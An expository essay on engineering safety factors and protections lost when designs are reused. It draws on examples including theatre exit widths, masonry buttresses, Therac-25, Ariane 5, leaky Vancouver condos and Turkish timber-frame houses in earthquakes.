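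Whether the lower factor is justified also depends on when the vessel was built. Suppose a wall was built 16 mm thick under the factor of 4, and rust has reduced it to 14 mm. The wall will pass if the owner recalculates with 3.5, but the steel and welds may predate the improvements that justified 3.5. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board reaffirmed in 2007 that owners may not use a higher stress than the code allowed for that material when the vessel was built.

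Some rules require more strength from older boilers. The US military's *UFC 3-430-07* sets a minimum factor of 6 for second-hand boilers with lap-riveted seams, where the plates overlap, and 5 for those whose plates meet edge to edge under riveted straps. It gives no reason for the difference, but there is an obvious mechanical one. The pull on overlapping plates is slightly out of line, so the seam bends each time the pressure rises, and a crack can grow where the overlap hides it. Investigators blamed a crack of this kind for the Brockton explosion.

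### Two and a half minutes to leave a theatre

British fire guidance bases exit widths on the time a crowd needs to get out. *Why fire evacuation exit advice is based on false premises* (Sandland-Taylor, 2022) traces that time to a single fire. On 9 May 1911, the stage of the Empire Palace Theatre in Edinburgh caught fire during a show by an illusionist called the Great Lafayette. He and several others died, but the audience of about 3,000 escaped.

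A 1934 Home Office safety manual cited the evacuation as a success and put its length at around two and a half minutes. A 1952 government study cited it again and adopted the figure as a basis for calculation. Judging by how long theatres took to empty on ordinary nights, the study concluded that there would be no serious risk of panic at that speed. It also assumed that 40 people a minute could pass through each 21 inches (about 525 mm) of exit width, so one such unit serves 40 × 2.5 = 100 people. Approved Document B, the current guidance for England, no longer mentions the time, but it allows 220 people for an exit two units wide.

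The link between the fire and the rule is therefore well documented, but the evacuation time of two and a half minutes is not. *Empire Palace Destroyed*, a newspaper report printed two days after the fire, says the theatre emptied in four minutes, and The Spectator (1911) says only "a few minutes". Neither is a measurement, and the newspaper relied on a cabled report, but neither supports the two-and-a-half-minute figure. Sandland-Taylor names nobody who timed the evacuation.

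A more colourful version, that the figure is the length of the national anthem the orchestra played while people left, looks like folklore. A blog post, Stuff Nobody Cares About's *The Strange Origin Of Modern Building Fire Laws In Britain*, quotes it from Luke Bisby, a professor of fire and structures at Edinburgh, who introduced it with "I'm told". The orchestra did play the anthem, as the newspaper confirms. But the passage Sandland-Taylor quotes from the 1952 study relies on the time taken to clear the building and on theatres in normal use, and does not mention the anthem.

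The audience had several protections that regulators did not build into the figure. The stage manager knew that the fire was not part of the act and told the orchestra to play the anthem, which customarily ended an evening and brought people to their feet. The staff held monthly fire drills and had kept the exits clear. Sandland-Taylor credits the fire curtain with holding back most of the heat and smoke, although according to an account from the University of Birmingham, it stuck on the way down.

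The calculation assumes that people start moving at once, flow steadily and use every exit. Audiences often wait, then leave the way they came in. NFCC's *Human Behaviour in Fires Summary Report* (2023) concludes that the time people take to react to an alarm matters at least as much as the time they take to reach an exit. Suppose 1,000 people have ten units of exit width, each passing 40 people a minute, which is enough to empty the hall in two and a half minutes. If they hesitate for two minutes and then all use the four units at the main entrance, the last person leaves after 2 + 1,000/(4 × 40) = 8.25 minutes.

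Sandland-Taylor thinks the guidance has usually worked because most fires leave people more time, and crowds generally pass through exits faster, than it assumes. The American Theatre Catalog (1949) assumed a flow of 60 people a minute and expected a theatre to empty in under two minutes. Wide exits protect people, but the exact evacuation time is a choice within a broad range, and some fires fall outside that range. The 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people, left much less time to escape.

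### Why masonry proportions work at any size

Builders of medieval and Renaissance churches set the sizes of arches and buttresses by proportion, without calculating stresses. One old French rule sets the thickness of a semicircular vault's buttress at a quarter of the vault's span. Jacques Heyman, a structural engineer at Cambridge, explained in *The Stone Skeleton* (1966) why such rules could be sound, and Santiago Huerta, a Spanish historian of construction, developed the argument in *Galileo Was Wrong* (2006).

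Heyman assumed that masonry joints cannot resist being pulled apart, that stresses are too low to crush the stone, and that friction prevents the blocks from sliding. Under these assumptions, the stability of masonry depends on the line of thrust, the path that compressive force follows from block to block down to the ground. This line behaves like a hanging chain turned upside down. The chain is in pure tension, and the inverted curve is in pure compression.

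As long as the line of thrust stays inside the stone, it presses each joint together. Where the line reaches the surface, the joint can open like a hinge, and with enough hinges the arch collapses. Heyman showed that an arch will stand if at least one line balances the loads and fits within the stone, so an engineer need not know where the real line runs. For a semicircular arch carrying only its own weight, the thinnest ring that can contain such a line is about 11% of the radius, or 0.55 m for a radius of 5 m.

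A buttress is simpler to calculate. Let *H* be the vault's horizontal push on each metre of wall, acting at the top of a solid buttress of height *h* and thickness *b*, and let *γ* be the weight of a cubic metre of stone. The push tends to tip the buttress over its outer bottom edge with a moment of *H* × *h*. The weight, *γ* × *b* × *h*, acts halfway across the thickness and resists with a moment of *γ* × *b* × *h* × *b*/2. The buttress stands if

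*γb*²*h*/2 > *Hh*, which gives *b* > √(2*H*/*γ*).

The height cancels out, because a taller buttress gives the push more leverage but also weighs more. A rule that ignores height, like the French one, is therefore less careless than it looks. (The calculation omits the weight of the vault pressing down on the buttress, which helps.)

If a vault spans 8 m and pushes outward with 20 kN per metre of wall, a buttress of stone weighing 20 kN per cubic metre must be at least √2 m (1.41 m) thick to avoid tipping. The quarter-span rule gives 2 m, which provides twice the resistance needed, and the line of thrust meets the ground 0.5 m inside the outer edge. If every dimension is doubled, the vault weighs four times as much per metre of wall, so it pushes with 80 kN per metre. The buttress is then 4 m thick, and the line of thrust meets the ground 1 m inside the edge. That distance is still a quarter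 of the thickness, and the resistance to tipping is still twice what is needed.

Doubling the size doubles the stress, but the stress is very low to begin with. If the smaller buttress is 10 m high, the greatest stress at its base is about 0.53 MPa, while a medium sandstone crushes at about 40 MPa. A column of that sandstone would have to be 2 km tall to be crushed by its own weight.

Galileo had a different kind of structure in mind in *Two New Sciences* (1638), where he argued that builders cannot enlarge a structure indefinitely in the same proportions. A beam resting on two supports bends under its own weight, which stretches its lower face. In modern terms, the greatest stress in a rectangular beam of length *L* and depth *d* is

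*σ* = 3*γL*²/(4*d*).

Doubling both *L* and *d* multiplies the top by four and the bottom by two, so the stress doubles. For a beam of the same stone, 4 m long and 0.4 m deep, the stress is 3 × 20 × 16/(4 × 0.4) = 600 kN per square metre, or 0.6 MPa. If the stone breaks in bending at 4 MPa, the beam's safety factor is nearly 7, but it fails under its own weight once its length and depth have been doubled three times.

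| Scale | Beam length | Beam: bending strength ÷ stress | Buttress: resistance to tipping ÷ push | Buttress: crushing strength ÷ stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m | 6.7 | 2 | 75 |
| 2 | 8 m | 3.3 | 2 | 38 |
| 4 | 16 m | 1.7 | 2 | 19 |
| 8 | 32 m | 0.8 (breaks) | 2 | 9 |

To keep the stress constant, a builder has to increase the depth with the square of the length, so the 8 m beam must be 1.6 m deep instead of the 0.8 m that copying the proportions would give. Huerta objects that Galileo extended this argument to buildings in general. It is correct for beams, where strength is the limit, but masonry builders were right to copy proportions, because whether an arch stands depends on its shape.

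A builder who copies the proportions of a stone buttress thus also copies its protection against tipping, even without knowing any mechanics. But the protection depends on conditions that cannot be seen from outside, such as whether the buttress is solid. If a later builder makes an identical-looking 2 m buttress that is hollow and weighs half as much, the resisting moment halves. The line of thrust then moves to the outer edge, and the buttress is about to tip.

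Copying a design at a smaller scale causes the opposite problem from Galileo's beam. Halving every dimension of a stone bridge reduces its weight to an eighth, but the carts that cross it still weigh the same. Each cart is therefore eight times heavier relative to the arch and pushes the line of thrust further towards the edge of the stone.

### How much of a rule is convention?

A sceptic could call many of these numbers mere convention, since they are round and nobody derived them. According to Brahma and colleagues, the French engineer Bélidor recommended in 1729 that walls be made a quarter thicker to allow for unknowns. A fifth or a third might have served equally well. NASA's factors for untested structures vary widely. The Skylab programme used 3.0 for a launch shroud, the Goddard Space Flight Center recommends 2.6, and the Space Station rules permitted 2.0 for some structures. Differences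 in risk may explain some of that spread, but Modlin and Zipay describe the general use of 2.0 as a misconception.

Personality also influences safety factors. *On the Social Psychology of the Safety Factor* (1972), a detailed study of how one practising mechanical engineer designed, concludes that behavioural factors sometimes outweighed technical ones in his work. A study of one engineer cannot show how common this is, but the finding fits the history of the 1.5 factor, in which two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same flight data.

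An arbitrary number can still protect people. The quarter-span rule is conventional in that two-ninths of the span would also hold up the vault in the example. But a buttress thinner than 1.41 m, about 18% of that span, falls whatever the profession has agreed. Nobody has found such a threshold for the aircraft factor, and there may not be one, since each reduction makes the aircraft vulnerable to a few more of the loads it might meet. A shared aircraft factor also keeps strength consistent across every copy of every vehicle, which Zipay and colleagues give as its purpose, and any agreed value near 1.5 would do this.

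The story of a rule's origin is a poor guide to whether the rule prevents failures. Aerospace designers keep bolts at least two bolt diameters from the edge of a metal part so that they don't tear out. The engineering writer surjan reports that the minimum was "apparently" 1.5 diameters until the Comet airliner crashes of the 1950s, but cites no document. The rule helps prevent tear-out even if that story is false.

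## Accidents and defects after a design was reused or changed without its protections

If old designs contain protections that nobody wrote down, we would expect engineers who reuse or change those designs to sometimes lose a protection and cause harm. Investigators have described such losses in a radiotherapy machine, a rocket, a refrigerator and the walls of apartment buildings. The cases differ in what the earlier design contained, who knew what it was for, and what engineers hoped to gain by the change.

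### The Therac-25 radiation machine

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a Canadian cancer-treatment machine, gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. No official body investigated the whole series. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account, which two computer scientists compiled from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

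The machine accelerates a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration and the electrons treat the patient directly. For deeper tumours, the beam hits a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that the filter absorbs so much that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment. A turntable moves the parts for each mode into place. Its third position has only a mirror for lining up the patient, and the beam should never come on there. The main danger is therefore a high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

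Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, had previously made the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 by adding computers to accelerators that already worked without them. Both machines kept the accelerators' hardware safety features. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent unsafe actions, and separate circuits to monitor the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware because software could do the checking. Leveson and Turner note that other companies were also deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense.

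The Therac-25 software grew out of the Therac-6 program, begun in 1972, and borrowed routines from the Therac-20 for electron treatment. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

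In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man with electrons. The overdose happened as follows:

1. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, filled in the rest of the prescription and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One part of the program began to set up the beam for X-rays. This included setting several magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
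3. She noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom before the 8 seconds were over.
4. The program should have looked for such changes throughout the 8 seconds. A programming error made it stop looking after the first short delay, so it missed the correction.
5. Another part of the program did read the correction, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
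6. The software did not compare the two settings. The screen displayed "beam ready", and when the operator turned the beam on, the patient received a beam set for X-rays without the target or filter in its path.

The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that the man received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the machine's dose meters, which registered an underdose. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed, which gave the man a second dose. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault at the same clinic fatally injured another man.

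AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault after the first accident. After the second, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it by working with the operator and practising until he could type as fast as she did.

The Therac-20 had the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that certain ways of editing a prescription triggered the error. The students had been triggering it because they made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. The older machine's protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. This reduced a potentially fatal error to a nuisance, and users had no reason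 to connect a blown fuse with the software.

AECL's engineers knew in general what interlocks were for, since manufacturers had traditionally used them to ensure that the turntable was in the right place. But there is no sign that anyone knew the interlocks were compensating for a programming error. The earlier machines' good record depended on both their software and their hardware, and AECL reused the software without all of the hardware. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, so it does not transfer with reused software.

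A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the program repeatedly added 1 to a variable, and it checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at such a moment, while the turntable was still in the mirror position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

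AECL fixed this by giving the variable a constant value other than zero. By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had concluded that software alone could not be relied on for safety, and AECL also added hardware. A new circuit shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, an independent sensor measured the turntable's position, and an interlock kept the beam off if the position was wrong. A clinic in Vancouver had already fitted its own interlock, which AECL had called redundant.

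The FDA had originally allowed the Therac-25 to be sold under a procedure for devices substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. The machine's resemblance to earlier products gave the FDA little information about the protection that AECL had removed.

The Therac-25 accidents are unusually good evidence because the same software error occurred in the Therac-20, which had interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked. However, nobody established what caused three of the six overdoses, and Leveson and Turner had to infer much about how AECL developed its software. At Tyler, an unplugged video link and a broken sound link to the treatment room also contributed. Interlocks are also visible parts with a familiar purpose, so the only thing left unwritten was how much depended on them.

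Restoring the hardware does not always fully solve the problem. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996. After about 37 seconds it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software from the smaller Ariane 4. Its technical findings are very well supported, because investigators recovered both guidance units from the wreckage, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation.

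The guidance units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They were practically the same as those on Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned the sensors while the rocket stood on the launch pad. The routine had no use after lift-off, but Ariane 4's engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could then restart it without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. Launch crews had used this feature once, in 1989.

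Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The Board presumed the project kept it because engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The engineers Eckert and colleagues interviewed kept old features for much the same reason.

While it ran, the routine calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It stored this number in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations. Half of them represent negative numbers, so the integer must satisfy

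−32,768 ≤ *n* ≤ 32,767.

On Ariane 4 the value stayed within this range. If it had never exceeded 16,000, for example, the format could have held a value slightly more than twice as large, but 2.1 times as large would have been 33,600, above the format's maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 followed a different path early in its flight and built up much more horizontal velocity, so the conversion failed. The routine would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

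The active guidance unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which ran the same software and had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow, which tore off its boosters and triggered its self-destruct system.

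The second unit was a backup, but it protected only against random faults. If each unit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But an error in their shared software would disable both units, so if that error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, the chance of losing both is still 1 in 1,000. The Board found that the Ariane programme habitually planned for random hardware failures and treated software as correct until someone showed it was faulty.

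Engineers had considered that a conversion might fail. They analysed the code, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a maximum workload target of 80%, and they reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several levels of the project agreed to this decision.

The source code did not explain the decision to leave some variables unprotected. The Board concluded that the volume of project documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended this. It found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the guidance units, so a supplier who met every stated requirement would not have found the problem.

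A ground test with simulated flight signals would have found the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of complete flights, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for that decision, but saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

The protection thus came from the way Ariane 4 flew, so even an exact copy of the code could not include it. This counts against the transmission proposition. The case is also a problem for the advice to stay close to conventional designs, because engineers had kept the alignment routine's extra running time as a precaution, and without it the rocket would not have been lost in this way.

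Three years before the Ariane 5 launch, Leveson and Turner wrote that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit something or mishandle the conditions of use, and that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual. The Ariane 5 accident fits this description well, because the conversion worked as written for every value its developers expected.

### General Electric's refrigerator compressor

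General Electric's 1986 refrigerator compressor proved unreliable, but Ferguson's account in Invention & Technology mentions no injuries. The compressor squeezes the gas that carries heat out of the cabinet. The company had used reciprocating compressors, in which a piston moves back and forth, since the 1920s. It replaced them with rotary compressors, already common in air conditioners, because managers expected them to be much cheaper to build.

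Rotary compressors run fast, which makes them hard to cool and lubricate. In an air conditioner, a stream of air passes over the compressor's body and cools the oil sealed inside. A refrigerator has no such airstream, and the designers did not add one. The rotary compressor's record in air conditioners therefore depended partly on the air conditioner's airflow.

The company began to test the new compressors for the assumed lifetime of a refrigerator but cut the tests short. None had failed by then. The technician who ran the tests, who had worked in the laboratory for thirty years, saw parts discoloured by heat, bearing surfaces that looked worn and a black, oily crust. These were signs that the oil was breaking down, but his superiors discounted his opinion.

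The refrigerators sold well, but problems began after almost a year. The company eventually replaced more than a million rotary compressors with reciprocating ones, at a cost of about $450 million.

The company could probably have found out about the cooling problem. Its designers had little experience of rotary compressors, and they turned down a consultant's suggestion of a joint venture with a more experienced Japanese firm. Ferguson does not say whether air-conditioner makers had ever written down that their compressors needed the airstream.

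Ferguson's version is weaker evidence than the Therac-25 and Ariane investigations. He retells a single Wall Street Journal article and uses it to support his thesis that engineers were losing practical judgment. He also reports that the design required tolerances smaller than those of any mass-produced machine, so parts might have worn out even with better cooling. He does not separate the effect of the missing airstream from the effects of tight tolerances and hurried testing.

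### Leaking apartment buildings

In the 1980s and 1990s, developers on the coast of British Columbia built many three- and four-storey wood-framed apartment buildings. Rain got into the walls of a large number of them and rotted the wood. By 2003 the province's Homeowner Protection Office had identified about 65,000 leaky condominiums (individually owned apartments), according to Construction Links.

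A provincial commission led by former premier Dave Barrett reported on the problem in 1998. Drawing on its report, Miller Thomson (2016) lists the style's common features: roof parapets without overhangs or eaves, stucco walls, open walkways, arched windows and complicated joints in the cladding. The style is familiar from southern California, where far less rain falls than in Vancouver.

An overhang keeps much of the rain off the wall below it, and the wall's construction provides the rest of the protection. In a face-sealed wall, the outer surface and its joints must keep out all the water. A concealed-barrier wall has a second water-resistant layer behind the cladding. A rainscreen wall also has a cavity between the two, so that water that gets through the cladding can drain away and the wall can dry. Flashings, thin strips that lead water outwards, protect the joints around windows and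 balconies. Innovation's *Leaky Condos* (2017) reports that most of the walls with problems were face-sealed.

The best evidence on causes is the *Survey of Building Envelope Failures in the Coastal Climate of British Columbia* (1996), which engineers carried out for CMHC, Canada's federal housing agency. They compared 37 buildings that had problems with 9 that did not. Most of the water came from outside and entered at windows, balconies, walkways and similar junctions. Walls under overhangs had fewer problems. In every failed wall, water had got in faster than the wall could drain and dry, and walls on this coast dry very little in winter.

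One of these protections can make up for the loss of another. Suppose wind drives 2 litres of water a month through a joint beside a window, and the wall can dry only half a litre a month. Over a five-month winter, (2 − 0.5) × 5 = 7.5 litres of water build up in the wall. An overhang that reduces the leak to half a litre a month prevents this, and so does a cavity that drains the other 1.5 litres a month. A builder who removes one of the two may see no harm and conclude that it was only decoration, but the wall rots after somebody removes the other.

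Besides its appearance, the new style may have offered more floor space. Cities limit a building's total floor area in proportion to the area of its site. *The Barrett Commission of Inquiry into the Quality of Condominium Construction* (Timm, 1998), written by the city's chief building inspector, quotes the commission's advice that cities should stop counting the outer layers of walls, and walkways and top-floor balconies under roofs, towards this limit, which implies that the rules penalised such features. In a four-storey building measuring 30 m by 12.5 m, with a perimeter of 85 m, making the walls 40 mm thicker would use about 85 × 0.04 × 4 = 13.6 square metres of the permitted area, roughly one bedroom. A developer who maximised saleable space within the rules would have had a reason to leave the cavity out.

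It is less clear who knew what the older features did. Timm wrote that exceptions in the building code had allowed practices unsuited to the local climate, which suggests that code writers knew of at least some of the hazard. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Leaky condo crisis flares up again*, documents reportedly suggest that the federal housing agency knew about rain penetration as early as 1981. None of this establishes that earlier builders adopted overhangs because of leaks, so the case is better evidence that overhangs protected buildings than of why builders adopted them.

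Participants also disagreed about the cause. Designers blamed poor construction, and Timm considered the shortage of skilled tradespeople significant. The survey traced the faulty junctions to both design and construction, and less to materials and maintenance. In a later review, the province's building envelope council (BCBEC, 2023) listed missing and poor details among the significant contributors and recommended that designers draw more details, at a larger scale and in three dimensions. If a drawing does not show how to keep water out of a corner, the result depends on whether the worker who builds the corner already knows how.

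The Barrett Commission called for more than half a billion dollars in aid to owners. The Homeowner Protection Office paid $350 million to over 11,000 owners, or about $32,000 each, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer. Those payments covered only part of the damage, which Construction Links says cost the province's economy billions of dollars.

New Zealand had leaking new homes too. Miller Thomson cites an April 2002 item from the Royal Society of New Zealand whose headline includes the phrase "huge nationwide repair bill".

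### Where the missing protections resided

The table sorts the cases by where the protection was in relation to the part that engineers reused or imitated.

| Case | Earlier protection | Where it resided | Whether anyone knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | A flight path that kept a number small | Conditions of use | Yes, but the source code did not give the reason |
| GE compressor | Airstream over the compressor | Conditions of use | Unclear; the designers ignored the difference |
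| Therac-25 | Hardware interlocks | Machine around the reused software | Their purpose, yes; the fault they covered, no |
| Vancouver apartments | Overhangs, drainage and drying | Geometry and detailing | Partly |

In three of the four cases, the protection was outside the thing engineers reused, so copying that thing more carefully would not have helped. They would have had to ask how its old surroundings had protected it. Vancouver is the exception, because a builder who copied an older local house, with its eaves and layered walls, could have reproduced much of the protection without understanding it.

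Of these accidents, only the Therac-25 case involved a danger that apparently nobody had recognised. The Ariane partners knew about theirs and had discussed it. The accidents are therefore better evidence that organisations lose track of the reasons for design decisions than that designs contain many protections nobody knew about.

### Hindsight and selection in accident reports

Accident reports, like the historians' archives, are biased towards failures. Investigators start from a failure and look for what could have prevented it, and they often find a protection that an earlier design had.

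To see how large the bias can be, suppose engineers make 1,000 changes, each of which removes one old feature. Fifty of those features were protective, and in ten of those fifty cases the hazard occurs and causes an accident. All ten accident reports will describe a missing protection, although 95% of the removals were harmless and only 1% led to an accident. The reports would look the same if 500 of the features had been protective and the hazard had occurred in only ten of those cases, so a reader cannot tell from accident reports alone how many of the removed features were protective.

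The investigations do describe a few omissions that caused no accident, at least for a time. Ariane's engineers left three variables unprotected, and only one of them caused the rocket to fail. The Therac-25 in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. The machine had been dangerous all along, which shows why a record without accidents is hard to interpret.

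Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decisions that led to it. In *Cold Competition*, Magaziner and Patinkin (1989) presented General Electric's compressor as an example of how investment in technology and people could keep jobs in the United States. They treated its extreme tolerances as an achievement, since nobody had mass-produced anything so precise. After the recall, Ferguson cited the same tolerances as a sign of bad judgment. His account of the technician has a similar weakness, because an experienced technician may express doubts about many products that turn out well, and Ferguson does not say how often this technician had been right.

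The Ariane Board acknowledged that a software error of this kind is not easy to detect, and that reviewers on a project of that size successfully deal with thousands of potential failures. Before the launch, the assumption about horizontal bias was one of a great many. It stands out in the Board's account because the rocket exploded.

The survey in British Columbia comes closest to correcting for selection, because it included buildings without problems. But it included only nine of these, and the engineers did not choose the sample at random. They warned against applying its statistics to all the area's low-rise apartment buildings. Developers had completed about 600 of these between 1985 and 1991. Buildings with overhangs may also have had simpler shapes or more careful builders. A random sample of the 600, with overhangs recorded before anyone opened the walls, would have shown how often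 walls without overhangs stay dry.

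## Surveys of buildings after earthquakes

A strong earthquake shakes every building in a district, so surveyors, unlike accident investigators, can count the buildings that stood as well as those that fell. They can often compare old and new construction too, because the two stand side by side. Surveys after three earthquakes in the 1990s gave conflicting results. Traditional houses did far better than modern blocks in Turkey but far worse in Japan. In California, engineers found cracks in the modern steel frames they had trusted most.

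### Timber frames and concrete blocks in Turkey

On 17 August 1999 an earthquake struck north-western Turkey. It destroyed more than a third of homes in parts of the towns of Gölcük and Adapazarı, and almost all the destroyed homes were in reinforced concrete buildings. Clusters of older houses still stood among the ruins. Their builders had used a method called hımış, in which a timber frame holds thin panels of brick or rubble.

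*The Earthquake Resistance of Traditional Timber and Masonry Dwellings in Turkey* (Gülkan and Langenbach, 2004) reports counts by two Turkish researchers, Gülhan and Güney, who compared the two kinds of building. Gülkan is a structural engineer, and Langenbach works in building conservation.

| District | Type | Buildings | Collapsed or heavily damaged | Moderately damaged | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
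| Hills above Gölcük | Concrete, 4–7 storeys | 814 | 60 (7.4%) | Not given | 287 |
| Hills above Gölcük | Traditional, 2–3 storeys | 789 | 4 (0.5%) | Not given | 3 |
| Adapazarı | Concrete | 930 | 257 (27.6%) | 558 (60%) | Not given |
| Adapazarı | Traditional | 400 | 0 | 95 (24%) | Not given |

Above Gölcük, the concrete buildings were about 15 times as likely as the traditional houses to collapse or suffer heavy damage. About 96 times as many people died in them, but this overstates the structural difference. An average of 4.8 people died per badly damaged concrete building, against 0.75 per badly damaged traditional house, partly because a seven-storey block has more people in it. Deaths per resident would be a fairer measure, but Gülkan and Langenbach do not give the number of residents. They also do not explain how the researchers chose the buildings, and they count collapse and heavy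 damage together.

The two groups differed in height as well as materials. According to Öztekin and Yıldırım, damaged houses from 1950 to 1970 had two or three storeys, while those built after 1985 mostly had four to eight, so age and height are hard to separate. The sideways force on a building is roughly its mass times its acceleration, so a heavy block needs a much stronger frame than a light house. Adapazarı also stands on poorer soil, and soft soil tends to amplify slow shaking, which tall buildings respond to more than low ones do.

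Many of the concrete buildings were also badly made. The World Housing Encyclopedia (2024) describes Turkish frames with no walls on the ground floor, brittle walls that overhung the frame on the floors above, poor concrete and badly detailed reinforcement. Gülkan and Langenbach add that contractors needed no formal qualifications and that the developer paid the engineer who was supposed to supervise the site. They photographed a house under reconstruction where builders were mixing concrete on the ground with a garden hose.

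Gülkan and Langenbach argue that well-built concrete can resist earthquakes at any height, so they blame the whole process of design, construction and inspection for failures. If they are right, the survey suggests that hımış, unlike concrete, tolerates uneven workmanship, but it does not show that timber and brick are better than concrete. That tolerance, which no drawing would mention, is a valuable protection in a country where few buildings get a competent inspection.

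One pair of buildings near Düzce comes closer to a fair comparison. A three-storey concrete building was severely damaged and needed almost all its hollow clay blocks replaced, while the two-and-a-half-storey hımış house beside it lost only some stucco. But this is a single pair, which Langenbach photographed to illustrate the difference.

### How a weak wall survives

A hımış wall looks too flimsy for an earthquake. It is only 10 to 12 cm thick, its builders nailed the timbers together lightly, and the mortar is mud or weak lime. Gülkan and Langenbach explain how it survives:

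1. The ground moves sideways and the timber frame leans.
2. The brick panels are stiffer than the frame and cannot follow its shape. Because the mortar is weak, they slide along their joints and against the timbers instead of cracking through the bricks.
3. The sliding turns some of the energy of the shaking into heat through friction.
4. The upright timbers, seldom more than 60 cm apart, keep a crack in one panel from spreading to the next. If a panel falls out, the rest of the wall stays up.

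If a panel slides a distance *d* to each side of its resting position against a friction force *F*, it travels 4*d* in one full cycle and absorbs the energy

*E* = 4*Fd*.

If *F* is 2 kN and *d* is 5 mm, each panel absorbs 40 joules per cycle, and 100 panels absorb 4,000 joules. This equals the kinetic energy of a 50-tonne house swaying at 0.4 m per second. The panels can absorb this much in each of many cycles, whereas a brittle wall absorbs energy mainly once, when it breaks.

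Laboratory tests support this explanation. Portuguese researchers took sections of a related type of wall from an old building in Lisbon and pushed them back and forth until they nearly collapsed. The walls lost their plaster but kept absorbing energy over many cycles.

Strong mortar would therefore make the wall less safe, although a builder repairing it might well think it an improvement. Carpenters can also remove the protection by changing the frame. In one timber house in Istanbul, somebody had replaced most of the studs with hollow clay blocks, which Gülkan and Langenbach consider dangerous in an earthquake. Once plastered, such a wall looks much like a sound one.

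It is less certain that earthquakes gave rise to the method. Builders in England and Germany, where earthquakes were little threat, used similar frames for centuries, and hımış was cheaper than thick masonry or solid timber. Gülkan and Langenbach find indirect evidence in Portugal and Italy. After an earthquake destroyed central Lisbon in 1755, government engineers chose braced timber frames with masonry infill for the rebuilding, and Italians later patented similar systems. These engineers clearly recognised that the frames gave protection, but this does not show that Turkish carpenters did.

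Damage from smaller earthquakes can mislead builders. In June 2000 a magnitude 5.9 earthquake struck near the town of Orta. The plaster fell off hımış houses much as it had in the far stronger earthquakes of 1999, because the panels start to slide as soon as the shaking begins. Most concrete buildings had only slight damage, and inspectors recommended replacing some hımış houses with concrete ones. Walls of unreinforced rubble, another traditional method, did worst of all, collapsing and killing farm animals.

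### The old houses that had already fallen

A survey of old houses is subject to survivorship bias because it includes only those that are still standing. The weak ones may have collapsed in earlier earthquakes, rotted or been replaced by new buildings, so the survivors make the original construction look safer than it was.

Suppose carpenters build 1,000 houses. Half are sturdy, with a 2% chance of collapse in a strong earthquake, and half are weak, with a 50% chance. The first earthquake destroys about 260 houses, or 26%. After a second, about 480 sturdy and 125 weak houses remain. A third earthquake destroys about 72 of these 605, or 12%. No house has become stronger, but the collapse rate has more than halved because most of the weak houses had already collapsed.

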